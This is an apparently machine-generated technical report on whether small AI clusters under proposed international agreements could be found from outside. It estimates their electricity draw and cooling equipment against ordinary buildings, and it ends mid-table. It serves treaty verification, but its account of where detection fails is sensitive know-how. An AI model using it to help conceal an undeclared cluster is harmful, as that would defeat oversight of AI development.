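# Physical signatures of sub-megawatt AI clusters and the limits of detecting them

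## What a sub-megawatt AI cluster is and why its size matters

An AI cluster is a set of computers linked by a fast network so that they can work as one machine to train or run artificial-intelligence models. The largest hold more than 100,000 specialised chips and fill purpose-built sites. A sub-megawatt cluster holds from about a dozen to several hundred chips, draws less than one megawatt of electricity, and fits inside an ordinary building. Its electricity use is similar to that of offices, supermarkets and small server rooms. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would require governments to register some clusters of this size. Any such rule raises the practical question of whether an inspector with no list of addresses could find a cluster from outside, by the electricity it draws, the cooling equipment it needs or the heat it gives off.

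### Chips, servers and power

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computing. It has its own fast memory, because a model runs well only when its numbers are stored close to the circuits that multiply them. Accelerators are commonly compared with Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes (GB) of this memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion arithmetic operations per second at 16-bit precision. A chip that computes twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

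A server is a single computer in a metal case, and in AI work it usually holds eight accelerators. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a supercomputer centre, lists the other parts of one Nvidia server: two ordinary processors with 112 cores between them, 2 terabytes (TB) of system memory, ten solid-state drives and ten network adapters. These parts also draw power. Technicians mount servers in tall metal cabinets called racks and cable the racks together into a cluster.

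Kilowatts measure how fast a site uses electricity, and kilowatt-hours measure how much it has used. For example, a cluster of 100 H100s that draws 166 kilowatts (kW) at the meter when every machine runs at its full rating uses 166 kilowatt-hours in an hour, about 4,000 in a day and about 1.45 million in a year. The difference matters to anyone reading utility records, because a monthly bill for 120,000 kilowatt-hours could come from this cluster running day and night or from a workshop that draws 500 kW for eight hours a day and nothing after closing.

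Of those 166 kW, the servers and network equipment use 127.5, which is called the IT power. The other 38 or so go to cooling, power conversion losses and everything else on the site. The total is the facility power, and dividing it by the IT power gives the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which here is 1.3. An outside observer usually knows only the facility power and has to guess the PUE to estimate the number of chips. A site drawing 166 kW could hold about 118 H100s if its PUE were 1.1, but only about 81 if it were 1.6. At a PUE of 1.3, one megawatt supports roughly 600 H100s.

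A signature is a measurable physical trace of a facility, such as its electrical load, cooling equipment or heat. Detection means noticing that a load or heat source exists, while identification means establishing that it is an AI cluster and not a look-alike (a lawful building with a similar signature). For example, a utility detects every customer it bills, including the 100-chip cluster, but identifies almost none of them.

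Sub-megawatt AI clusters are hard to identify partly because ordinary buildings far outnumber them. Suppose a test flags every cluster but also wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary buildings. In a region with a million commercial buildings and twenty clusters, inspectors would visit about 10,000 ordinary buildings, or 500 for each cluster they found.

### Why anyone looks for clusters this small

Much of the work on verifying AI agreements leaves small clusters aside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, on the grounds that rules at that scale reach frontier development without intruding on smaller activities. That is a reasonable place to start, but a good deal of AI activity takes place on smaller clusters.

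Running a capable model takes only a few servers. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for anyone to download and run (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that at release it ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that draws on real users' sessions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 65.7 percent, against 66.4 for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5.

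Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out accelerators, lists K3.1 Pro's weights at 1.56 TB, the same size as those of its predecessor K3, and shows the model running on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a page from the makers of widely used model-serving software, likewise lists a minimum of eight GB300-type accelerators for K3, and it calls for several servers for real production traffic. Hyperstack, another rental company, served K3 on older chips, using 32 H100s in four servers, which would draw about 53 kW at the meter with a PUE of 1.3. At that ratio, a hundred H100s could hold three copies of the model.

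These are minimum figures, and a business with many customers would want more. According to Northflank, a hosting company, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production use of K3 and has published no minimum. Even 64 H100s would draw just a little over 100 kW.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new material, takes more memory than running the model. Spheron estimates that a light version called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, takes about one and a half times as much. For a model of this size that is 2.3 TB, which fits in the 2.56 TB of four H100 servers. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, takes about four times as much memory as running the model, and the total depends heavily on precision. Four times the compressed 1.56 TB file is 6.2 TB, which fits in the 8 TB of a hundred H100s. At 16-bit precision,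 the weights alone take 5.6 TB by 问舟's figure, and four times that would need 280 H100s drawing about 460 kW, still under half a megawatt. These multipliers are a vendor's rules of thumb, and a job that fits in memory may still run slowly.

For training a new model from scratch, the limit is time. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require approval and monitoring for training that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total, and would prohibit training above 10²⁴, a level slightly below that of models near the state of the art in August 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s, at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, a hundred H100s would reach 10²² in a little over a day and 10²⁴ in about four months. For further training of models that already existed when the agreement took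 effect, the draft sets the ceiling at 10²³, which a hundred H100s would reach in twelve days.

How dangerous a model of that scale would be changes as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have historically cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, which Scher and colleagues cite as a reason to restrict research as well as hardware. If that trend continued, the work of 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. The trend may not continue, and the research ban is meant to stop it. But each year that the trend continues, a detection method that works only on large sites becomes less useful.

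One objection is that the draft agreement aims mainly at training and would let people go on using existing models, so it is not meant to prevent a cluster from merely running K3.1 Pro. But the draft also says that if a model capable of catastrophic harm through ordinary use ever existed, controls would have to cover running it as well as training it. The relevant size would then be the few servers needed to run a model.

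### Registration thresholds in proposed agreements

The lowest threshold comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Their draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Member states would have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility and, within 120 days, submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

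A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. The chips count together if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building qualify, and so does a single GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia machine with 72 accelerators.

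The choice of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists would not exceed the limit by accident, while anyone who stayed below it would need those two years to reach the prohibited level of training. However, a higher limit would be easier to enforce. The drafters think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They say it is unclear whether this holds at 1,000 chips, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They concede that 16 is likely to be challenging and say they chose it partly because lower limits looked less and less feasible. They also leave room to lower the limit to eight.

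The original text counted only computing capacity. The memory limit was added later, in a change announced in April 2026, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why. The concern was that someone could spread training over many small sites, each below the registration limit. Such training was already forbidden, but the ban would have been hard to enforce if none of the sites were registered. MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of such a violation and multiplies the number of sites it requires by five. Both figures are rough, because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

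The change is considerable for newer chips. Nvidia's H200 computes at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. An owner could hold sixteen H200s without registering them under the original definition, but the amended one requires registration at ten. K3.1 Pro's weights alone exceed 1,280 GB, so any cluster that keeps the whole model in accelerator memory would have to be registered. Smaller models can still run on unregistered clusters. A server with eight H200s holds 1,128 GB, according to Discoverer, and vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists that configuration as verified for a one-trillion-parameter model from earlier in 2026.

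Other proposals set much higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals. Only three limit computing speed: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The MIRI draft requires monitoring, while the other two would require a licence.

| Proposal | Oversight begins at | In H100s | Facility power at a PUE of 1.3 |
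|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | 16 | about 27 kW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ operations per second | about 100 | about 170 kW |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ operations per second | about 1,000 | about 1.7 MW |

The conversion to H100s assumes 16-bit operations, as in the MIRI definition. Miotti and Aguirre also each set an outright ceiling at a hundred times their licensing level, which is roughly 10,000 H100s for Miotti and 100,000 for Aguirre. No government has adopted any of these schemes, and what an inspector would look for depends on which one is chosen. An undeclared cluster is one that its owner is required to register but has not. A hundred H100s would be about six times the limit in the MIRI draft, almost exactly at Miotti's licensing level, and a tenth of Aguirre's, so under Aguirre's scheme nobody would have to report them.

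### Failing to detect and failing to identify

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as thresholds fall, finding hidden sites becomes unreliable sooner than tracking new chips from the factory or monitoring known facilities. They judge that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but that detectability drops sharply below that size. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single open analysis, and more effort or better instruments might lower it. For now, the smallest site they consider reliably detectable is about 600 times larger than the smallest one the MIRI draft would put on a register. Sales records, whistleblowers and inspections might reveal some of the sites between those sizes without any physical signature.

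How much physical measurement can contribute depends on the size at which each method fails and how it fails. A thermal camera may never detect the warm exhaust of a small cluster if each pixel covers an area wider than the building, though a sharper camera might. An electricity meter can record the consumption of a 166 kW load to the kilowatt-hour, but if a nearby supermarket has a similar load, a more accurate meter won't help the analyst tell the two apart. The analyst would need some other difference between the buildings, and there may not be one.

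## How much electricity tens to hundreds of accelerators draw

To compare an AI cluster with a supermarket, an analyst first needs to estimate the cluster's load. The simplest method is to add up the manufacturer's power ratings, working up from the chip to the server, the rack and the whole facility. The result is close to the most the cluster could draw. Real clusters usually draw less, and their load can change several times a minute.

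### From one chip to one megawatt

An H100 built for servers has a power limit of 700 watts. Nvidia's carbon-footprint document, *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, lists a typical consumption of 5.6 kW for a baseboard of eight H100s, which is eight times the limit of one chip. Nvidia rates the complete server, the DGX H100, at a maximum of 10.2 kW. The other 4.6 kW supplies the rest of the server, including its fans and the switches that link the chips. The server's maximum works out to 1.275 kW per H100, and the chip itself accounts for a little over half of that.

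The same Nvidia guide lists the server's heat output as 38,557 British thermal units per hour, or 11.3 kW, which is higher than the maximum power draw it gives. A server running steadily cannot give off more heat than the electricity it takes in, so the two figures must describe different conditions or different versions of the specification. At 11.3 kW per server, 100 chips would need 141 kW instead of 127.5 kW. Adding up the labels on the power supplies gives a less accurate estimate. Each server has six 3.3 kW supplies, but two are spares, so the total of 19.8 kW is nearly twice the server's maximum draw.

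Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications*, a design guide for H100 installations, describes four servers per rack as typical, for a total of 40.8 kW, and advises against more because of the heat. Each server holds eight chips, so a cluster of about a hundred chips would have either 12 servers (96 chips, rated at 122 kW) or 13 servers (104 chips, rated at 133 kW). The 13-server cluster would need four racks, with only one server in the last.

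The figure of 166 kW at the meter for 100 chips assumes a PUE of 1.3. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. With those values, the same cluster would draw 153 or 179 kW. These values are for peak conditions, and the average over a year is somewhat lower because cooling works hardest on hot days.

At a PUE of 1.3, each H100 accounts for about 1.66 kW at the meter, so a site reaches one megawatt at 603 chips. The table below covers several site sizes and two of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The GB200 version consumes approximately 120 kW, according to Nvidia's *Hardware* page. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is now in full production, and Nvidia plans for 227 kW per rack at the highest power setting.

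| System | Racks | IT power at full rating | Facility power at a PUE of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 1 | 20.4 kW | 27 kW |
| 100 H100s | 4 | 127.5 kW | 166 kW |
| 256 H100s | 8 | 326 kW | 424 kW |
| 600 H100s | 19 | 765 kW | 995 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 | 1 | about 120 kW | about 156 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1 | 227 kW | 295 kW |

The H100 rows include the network cards and switches inside the servers but not separate network switches, storage or management computers. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for this equipment, based on expert advice and a reference design for the GB200. That would raise the 100-chip cluster to 145 kW of IT power and 189 kW at the meter, and a site would reach one megawatt at about 530 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the chip's rated power by 2.03, which gives a similar figure of 142 kW for 100 H100s before cooling.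 Both methods are meant for large installations, and a cluster of a dozen servers may need less supporting equipment per chip.

Other writers use a round figure of 1 kW per H100. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10,000 H100-equivalents as a 10 MW site and 100 as a 100 kW load, citing Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100. The round figure makes conversion easy, at a thousand chips per megawatt, and is accurate enough for comparing sites that differ in size by a factor of ten. It is also close to what servers draw in practice. But it leaves out cooling, which matters for a cluster near a specific limit. At full rating, 1,000 H100s would draw about 1.66 MW at the meter, rather than 1 MW.

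### Rated and measured draw

Engineers use power ratings to decide how much wiring and cooling to install. Such a rating is usually called thermal design power, which, according to Nvidia's glossary, "is not a prediction of observed workload power."

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server while it trained an image classifier and a language model with 13 billion weights (*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, 2024). The highest draw they measured was about 8.4 kW, 18 percent below the rated 10.2 kW, even with the accelerators almost fully busy. That is 1.05 kW per chip, so a hundred chips would draw 105 kW, or about 137 kW at the meter with a PUE of 1.3.

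Averages over a whole training run can be lower still. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) finds that estimates based on rated power differ from the measured draw of eight-chip H100 servers in training by 27 to 37 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for a statistical model fitted to measurements. The rating-based estimates are probably all too high, since a rating is a maximum. If so, 100 H100s in training would average roughly 93 to 100 kW before cooling.

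Individual chips can run close to their power limits. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran a stress test that pushed H100s to an average peak of 696 watts out of 700, and a separate test that took each of the server's processors to 339 watts out of 360. The server's power rating has to allow for the accelerators, processors, memory, drives and fans all running at their maximum at once, which seldom happens in ordinary AI work.

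Inference (running a finished model to answer requests) usually draws less power than training. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements in which an H100 drew 300 watts while handling one request and 600 watts while handling 128 at once. At those rates, the accelerators in a 100-chip cluster would draw 30 to 60 kW, and the rest of the server hardware would add to that. Vercellino and colleagues also cite earlier work by Patel and colleagues in cloud data centers, where training left only about 3 percent of the available power unused at its peaks and inference left about 21 percent. Servers answering separate requests mostly peak at different times, unlike servers training together, so their combined peak is lower than the sum of their individual peaks.

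All this makes it harder to estimate the number of chips from a meter reading. An analyst who sees a peak of 137 kW and divides by the full rating would count 82 H100s where there may be 100. Operators can also limit the power of each chip to fit more of them under a fixed supply. Nvidia sells a power-management system for this and says it allows up to 40 percent more accelerators within the same site limit. Nvidia's specification for a 100 MW site with that system lists 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kW each including cooling, while the 227 kW rack rating works out to 3.15 kW per chip before cooling.

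### How the load changes over time

When accelerators train one model together, each processes its own share of the data, and then they exchange results before any of them can continue. As a result, they tend to be all busy or all waiting at once.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power of individual accelerators ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Fine-tuning produced a repeating pattern in which power rose briefly during the forward pass, when the model processes a batch of text, and then fluctuated through the longer backward pass, when the software calculates how to correct the weights. Computation largely stopped when the software occasionally saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which an interrupted run can resume. Power then fell close to that of a chip that is active but has nothing to compute.

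Vercellino and colleagues measured larger groups, built from servers with four H100s and two processors each. When 16 of these servers trained an image generator, their 64 accelerators and 32 processors together drew between about 12 and 48 kW, compared with a rated maximum of 56 kW. The draw varied most while the software was testing the model by having it generate images.

The size of the swings and the average power both grew linearly with the number of servers, as one would expect from machines working in step. The total power of 16 servers running a synchronized job varies by closer to 16 times as much as that of one server. If the servers fluctuated independently, their swings would partly cancel, and the total would vary by only about four times as much. A cluster of 100 chips working on a single job can therefore swing by about as large a share of its load as one server can.

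Jobs also cause slower changes in power draw as they start and end. In the same experiments, fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight language model took 86 minutes on eight accelerators and 30 minutes on 64, including about three minutes of loading at the start. When a job ends, the load falls unless another is waiting. A small cluster with a full queue could therefore draw nearly constant power from hour to hour, while an identical one with occasional users would switch between high and low power. Faults can also interrupt the load, because a job that spans several servers stops on all of them if one fails, according to Nvidia's electrical guide.

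In inference the load follows demand. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) shows the power of an H100 rising and falling with the number of requests it is handling. Power jumps when a request arrives and the chip reads the prompt, stays level while it generates the answer, and drops when the answer is complete. Wang and colleagues found that the timing of requests affected the shape of the load more than any other factor they varied. When requests were sparse or irregular, accelerators fell idle between them, and the range of their combined power widened from about 20 watts to about 1,100. Under heavy demand, once a chip reached its power limit, further requests made users wait longer but hardly raised the power, and the load became smoother. A cluster that works through a large stored batch of requests can run close to its limit for hours, while the power of one that serves a company's staff would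 probably rise and fall with their working day.

An idle cluster still draws power. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 watts for each idle H100 and 64.1 watts for each idle CPU. A hundred H100s in DGX servers would have about 25 CPUs, and together they would draw about 9 kW when idle, or 7 percent of the cluster's full rating. Fans, memory, drives and network equipment would add to that, probably by a good deal.

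These measurements are a limited guide to what an outside observer would see. Wang and colleagues used sensors built into the accelerators, which can smooth out very short spikes, and their fine-tuning runs used only four chips at a time. Vercellino and colleagues left out fans and other server parts, and estimated a whole facility's load by simulation. Power supplies also affect what reaches the grid. In Nvidia's tests, the power a GB200 rack drew from the grid fluctuated with its computing load, whereas the newer GB300's power supplies store some energy and smooth the fluctuations. Even without this smoothing, a meter that records 15-minute averages would miss a swing lasting a few seconds. Its readings would still show longer-lasting patterns, including the starts and ends of jobs, the rhythm of demand and the idle level.

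### More computing per kilowatt, more kilowatts per rack

Newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Pilz and colleagues assembled data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that, among the leading ones, computing performance per watt of facility power rose by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Almost all of the gain came from better chips. Improvements in cooling and other building systems contributed less than 5 percent a year.

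At that rate, the power needed for a fixed amount of computing falls by a quarter each year and halves in about two years and five months. A workload that draws 166 kW on H100s would draw 92 kW on hardware two years newer and 51 kW on hardware four years newer. Across the confidence interval, the four-year figure ranges from 40 to 68 kW. However, the trend is based on the world's ten fastest machines at any given time, and small operators may keep older chips for longer. It is also calculated from theoretical speed and peak power, so it does not directly measure the electricity needed to complete a workload.

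Nvidia's specifications for the Vera Rubin rack provide a more recent check, but the result depends on numerical precision. At 16 bits, the precision in the MIRI definition of an H100-equivalent, the rack's 72 chips equal about 291 H100s and deliver 1.6 times as much computing per kilowatt of IT power as the DGX H100. At 8 bits, which Epoch AI uses in its definition because it believes most frontier training now runs at that precision, the rack equals about 637 H100s, and the gain is 3.6 times. From 2023, when H100s became widespread, to 2026, those gains average about 1.18 times a year for 16-bit work and 1.53 times for 8-bit work, one below and the other above the earlier trend. Most of the recent progress has been in low-precision arithmetic, so a rule that counts only 16-bit operations will understate how much training a new cluster can do.

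The power drawn by the smallest cluster that a treaty might cover is also falling. Four Rubin chips already exceed 16 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. Their share of a full rack's power is 12.6 kW, or about 16 kW at the meter, compared with 27 kW for 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Together with the 1.34-fold gain in hardware, this would cut the power needed to train a model of a given capability by a factor of four each year. If both trends held, in two years a job that occupies a 10 MW site today would need about 620 kW.

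While the power needed for a given amount of computing is falling, the power drawn by each rack is rising. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives 10 kW as a common figure for racks in data centers that do no AI work. A rack of four DGX H100 servers draws 41 kW, a GB200 NVL72 rack about 120 kW, and the Vera Rubin version 227 kW. Standard racks can also draw this much power. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* shows one that holds eight servers, with 64 Rubin chips between them, and draws about 225 kW. A rack covers roughly half a square metre of floor. Computing that once filled several rows of cabinets can now fit in a closet if the building can supply the power and remove the heat, so floor area is an increasingly poor guide to how much computing a building could contain.

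Converting a power reading into computing capacity also becomes harder without knowing the type of chip. At full rating and a PUE of 1.3, a 166 kW load could be 100 H100s, about 76 chips of the kind used in GB200 racks, or about 40 Rubin chips. The 40 Rubin chips would have the computing capacity of roughly 160 H100s at 16-bit precision and 350 at 8-bit.

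## Cooling equipment and how it compares with that of ordinary buildings

Almost all the electricity a 166 kW site uses becomes heat, whichever chips it contains, because servers store almost no energy and do no lasting mechanical work. This heat leaves the servers in warm air or liquid. Operators therefore have to install cooling in proportion to their computing, and some of that equipment has to be open to the outside air. Rows of it surround a very large data center, while a hundred H100s need about as much cooling equipment as a mid-sized office.

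### The heat balance

American engineers measure cooling in refrigeration tons. One ton is 12,000 British thermal units (Btu) per hour, or 3.517 kW, roughly the rate at which a ton of ice absorbs heat if it melts over a day. Removing the heat from the 100-chip cluster's 127.5 kW of IT power takes about 36 tons of cooling.

The cooling capacity has to exceed the IT power somewhat, because other equipment in the building also gives off heat. Epoch AI places the required capacity between IT power and facility power, or 36 to 47 tons for this cluster. In a small site, much of the extra heat can come from the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that bridges power cuts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) assumes efficiencies of 77 to 85 percent for these systems in small server rooms and 90 to 99 percent in AI data centers.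 At 85 percent, the losses would be 22.5 kW, raising the cooling load to 43 tons. At 77 percent, they would be 38 kW. That is the entire overhead at a PUE of 1.3, with no power left for air conditioning, so a cluster in an old server room could easily have a higher PUE.

Thirty-six tons of cooling is a fair working figure for a hundred H100s, but the actual load may be lower. Latif and colleagues measured a peak of 1.05 kW per chip in training, which would require only 30 tons.

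The amount of air needed follows from a short formula:

heat = air density × specific heat × airflow × temperature rise

Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and it takes about 1.005 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of it by 1°C. If the air warms by 12°C as it passes through the servers, the cluster needs 127.5 ÷ (1.2 × 1.005 × 12), or 8.8 cubic metres of air a second, to remove 127.5 kilowatts of heat. At a moderate speed of 5 metres a second, that flow would fill a duct 1.3 metres square. If the air warmed by only 6°C, the cluster would need twice as much.

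The cluster's airflow, about 18,700 cubic feet a minute, is high for four racks but about what an average American office building would need. *Commercial Service Clinic* (Telker 2020), a set of rules of thumb from an American equipment distributor, allows 1.1 cubic feet of air a minute for each square foot of office. At that rate, the cluster's airflow would supply an office of 17,000 square feet. The average American office building has 17,200, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *2018 CBECS* profile of offices.

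Unlike an office, a cluster can't go without cooling for long. If the cooling stopped in a room holding 100 cubic metres of air, 127.5 kW of heat would warm the air by about one degree a second, although the walls and the machines would absorb some of the heat. The cooling therefore has to run whenever the chips are working, at any hour and in any season.

### Which equipment suits which size

A direct-expansion (DX) unit moves heat with a refrigerant, a fluid that boils at a low temperature. The refrigerant evaporates in an indoor coil and absorbs heat from the room's air. A compressor then raises the refrigerant's pressure and temperature and pushes it to an outdoor coil called the condenser, where fans blow outside air across the coil until the refrigerant turns back into liquid. A valve lowers the pressure, and the cycle starts again. A packaged rooftop unit holds all of these parts in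 one cabinet and connects to the rooms by ducts. In a split system, only the condenser, often with the compressor, is outside.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory says DX systems are common in small and midsize data centers because they are simple and cheap. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024) defines a class of air-cooled commercial units with capacities from 65,000 to 760,000 Btu an hour, or 5.4 to 63 tons. The cluster's 36 tons is well within that range. The largest unit in this class could remove the heat of about 175 H100s, though an operator would probably prefer several smaller ones in case one failed.

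Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 12-metre container, sold by the equipment maker Vertiv, that holds about 100 kW of computing. Two to six DX units stand between its racks and release their heat through outdoor condensers. These condensers have the same shape as those on any other commercial building, but the paper's main text slightly overstates the point when it describes a site of this size as having no noticeable external cooling.

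An air-cooled chiller uses the same refrigerant cycle to chill water instead of air. Pumps send the water to coils indoors, and fans on the chiller blow outside air over its condenser. The chiller is a long horizontal box that sits outdoors on a roof or a concrete pad. Koopmanschap and Barten report that vendors' reference designs for 1 MW sites use air-cooled chillers, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory lists them as the usual choice where the purchase budget, water or space is limited. In Sustainability HQ's *Decoding Data Center Energy Consumption*, a manufacturer says that 2 MW is a common size for one chiller and that the newest size is 3 MW, or about 850 tons of cooling. One chiller could therefore serve any sub-megawatt cluster with capacity to spare. Chillers and DX units can serve some of the same heat loads, so an operator with 500 kW of heat to remove could buy one chiller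 or three large DX units.

A cooling tower works with a water-cooled chiller, which passes its heat to a separate loop of water instead of to the air. That water flows to the tower, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. Evaporating a litre removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a 10 MW site relying on evaporation alone would lose about four litres a second. Towers save electricity but need additional pumps, piping and water treatment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data center's own tower plant becomes economic at 5 to 10 MW, roughly the heat output of 4,000 to 8,000 H100s. If a building with a cluster of a hundred H100s has a tower, the tower almost certainly serves the rest of the building.

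### What liquid cooling changes

The newest racks give off too much heat for air to remove. A 227 kW Vera Rubin rack would need 15.7 cubic metres of air a second if the air warmed by 12 K as it passed through. The front of a rack measures little more than a square metre, so the air would have to move through it at about 13 metres a second. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, considers that air cooling has reached its practical limit for such dense equipment.

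Direct liquid cooling sends a coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. Litre for litre, water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as air, so the 100-chip cluster would need only 2.5 litres a second for the same 12 K temperature rise, which fits through a pipe 5 centimetres wide. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as two closed loops. One runs between the servers and a coolant distribution unit, and the other between that unit and the building's chiller. Inside the distribution unit, heat passes from one liquid to the other through thin metal plates that keep them separate.

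Some heat still escapes into the room. Giga Energy, a supplier, estimates that liquid cooling removes about 80 percent of the heat and that air has to cool the remaining parts, such as power supplies and memory. A 120 kW GB200 rack would then release 24 kW into the air, more than twice the output of an ordinary 10 kW rack. A site of this kind may have both a liquid loop and conventional air conditioning.

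The outdoor equipment changes less, because the heat still has to reach the atmosphere. If the loop ends at an air-cooled chiller, the equipment outside is the same as before. Warmer coolant allows the use of a dry cooler, a simpler machine that has a coil and fans but no compressor. According to longform.social, Nvidia announced in January 2026 that Vera Rubin accepts water at 45 °C. Outside air is nearly always cooler than that, so a dry cooler can often provide all the cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's model adds a water spray for hot days in some cases and a chiller as backup. To a passer-by, a dry cooler looks like any other metal box with fans. Its main differences from a chiller are that it uses less electricity and makes no compressor noise.

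### What stands on ordinary buildings

The broadest count of American cooling equipment comes from the Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey, which the U.S. Energy Information Administration runs every several years. The latest edition is from 2018, and the agency's updates page, *2018 Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey final results*, shows that it is still preparing the next questionnaire. The survey therefore omits installations since 2018, including nearly all H100-era computing, but the broad proportions have probably held because buildings keep their cooling equipment for many years.

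The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Table B4. Census region and division, number of buildings, 2018* (2021) gives a total of 5.92 million commercial buildings, of which 2.57 million, or 43 percent, have packaged air-conditioning units. Another 1.31 million have central air conditioners of the kind sold for houses. Only 202,000, or 3 percent, have central chillers. Among offices, 52 percent have packaged units. The survey covers only buildings of at least 1,000 square feet that are mainly commercial, so it leaves out factories, farms and homes, some of which have similar equipment.

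A DX unit is thus close to useless as a sign of computing, but a chiller is more informative. Koopmanschap and Barten call a chiller on a small or midsize commercial building unremarkable, citing the same survey, in which chillers serve 3 percent of buildings but 19 percent of floor space. Those figures imply that buildings with chillers are about six times as large as the average. VertPro's *How to Identify Cooling Type* (2023), a guide to recognising the equipment from outside, likewise associates chillers with offices and shops above 150,000 square feet and rooftop units with smaller ones. At Telker's rate for offices, a 150,000-square-foot building needs about 400 tons of cooling, while a 600-chip cluster needs about 218. If the cluster's operator chose a chiller and put it beside a 10,000-square-foot building, the combination would be uncommon, though it would also occur at hospitals,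 laboratories and other sites with heavy cooling needs.

Most U.S. commercial buildings with cooling towers are smaller than 200,000 square feet. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024) reports towers on 43 percent of buildings above that size and about 3 percent of smaller ones. Only 49,000 buildings are above that size, so about 21,000 large buildings have towers, compared with about 176,000 smaller ones. Many of the towers on smaller buildings are probably small, since the survey also counted towers that serve packaged units and heat pumps. An analyst would have to judge a tower's size as well as its presence.

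No comparable count exists for small AI clusters. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's model assigns every accelerated AI server to either the largest cloud companies' sites or large colocation centers, which rent space to many customers. It assigns none to office server rooms, where the laboratory expects simpler cooling and less efficient power supplies. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updated the model's shipment and power figures but kept its method and many of its assumptions. Any description of the rooftop cooling equipment at a typical 100-chip cluster is therefore inferred from what such equipment can do, and the real mix could differ.

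### Cooling capacity per floor area

Even if the cooling equipment is of an ordinary type, there may be an unusual amount of it. Telker allows one ton of cooling for every 373 square feet of office. Four racks and the aisles around them might occupy 320 square feet, or one ton for every 9 square feet. Anyone in the room would notice the difference, but an observer outside can only compare all the cooling equipment with the size of the whole building.

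Suppose the cluster occupies a room in an average office building of 17,200 square feet. The offices need 46 tons of cooling and the cluster adds 36, for a total of 82 tons, or one ton per 209 square feet. That is within the range of 200 to 300 square feet per ton that a different rule of thumb, from the building management trade publication FacilitiesNet, gives as normal for offices.

The same cluster would stand out in a smaller building. The table below shows how small a building with a cluster must be to exceed two cooling densities. The first is one ton per 200 square feet, the upper end for offices. The second is one ton per 107 square feet, which Telker gives for theaters, the densest ordinary use on the list. The table assumes the rest of the building is office space cooled at Telker's rate.

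| Cluster | Cooling for IT power | Airflow at a 12 K rise | Denser than offices below | Denser than theaters below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
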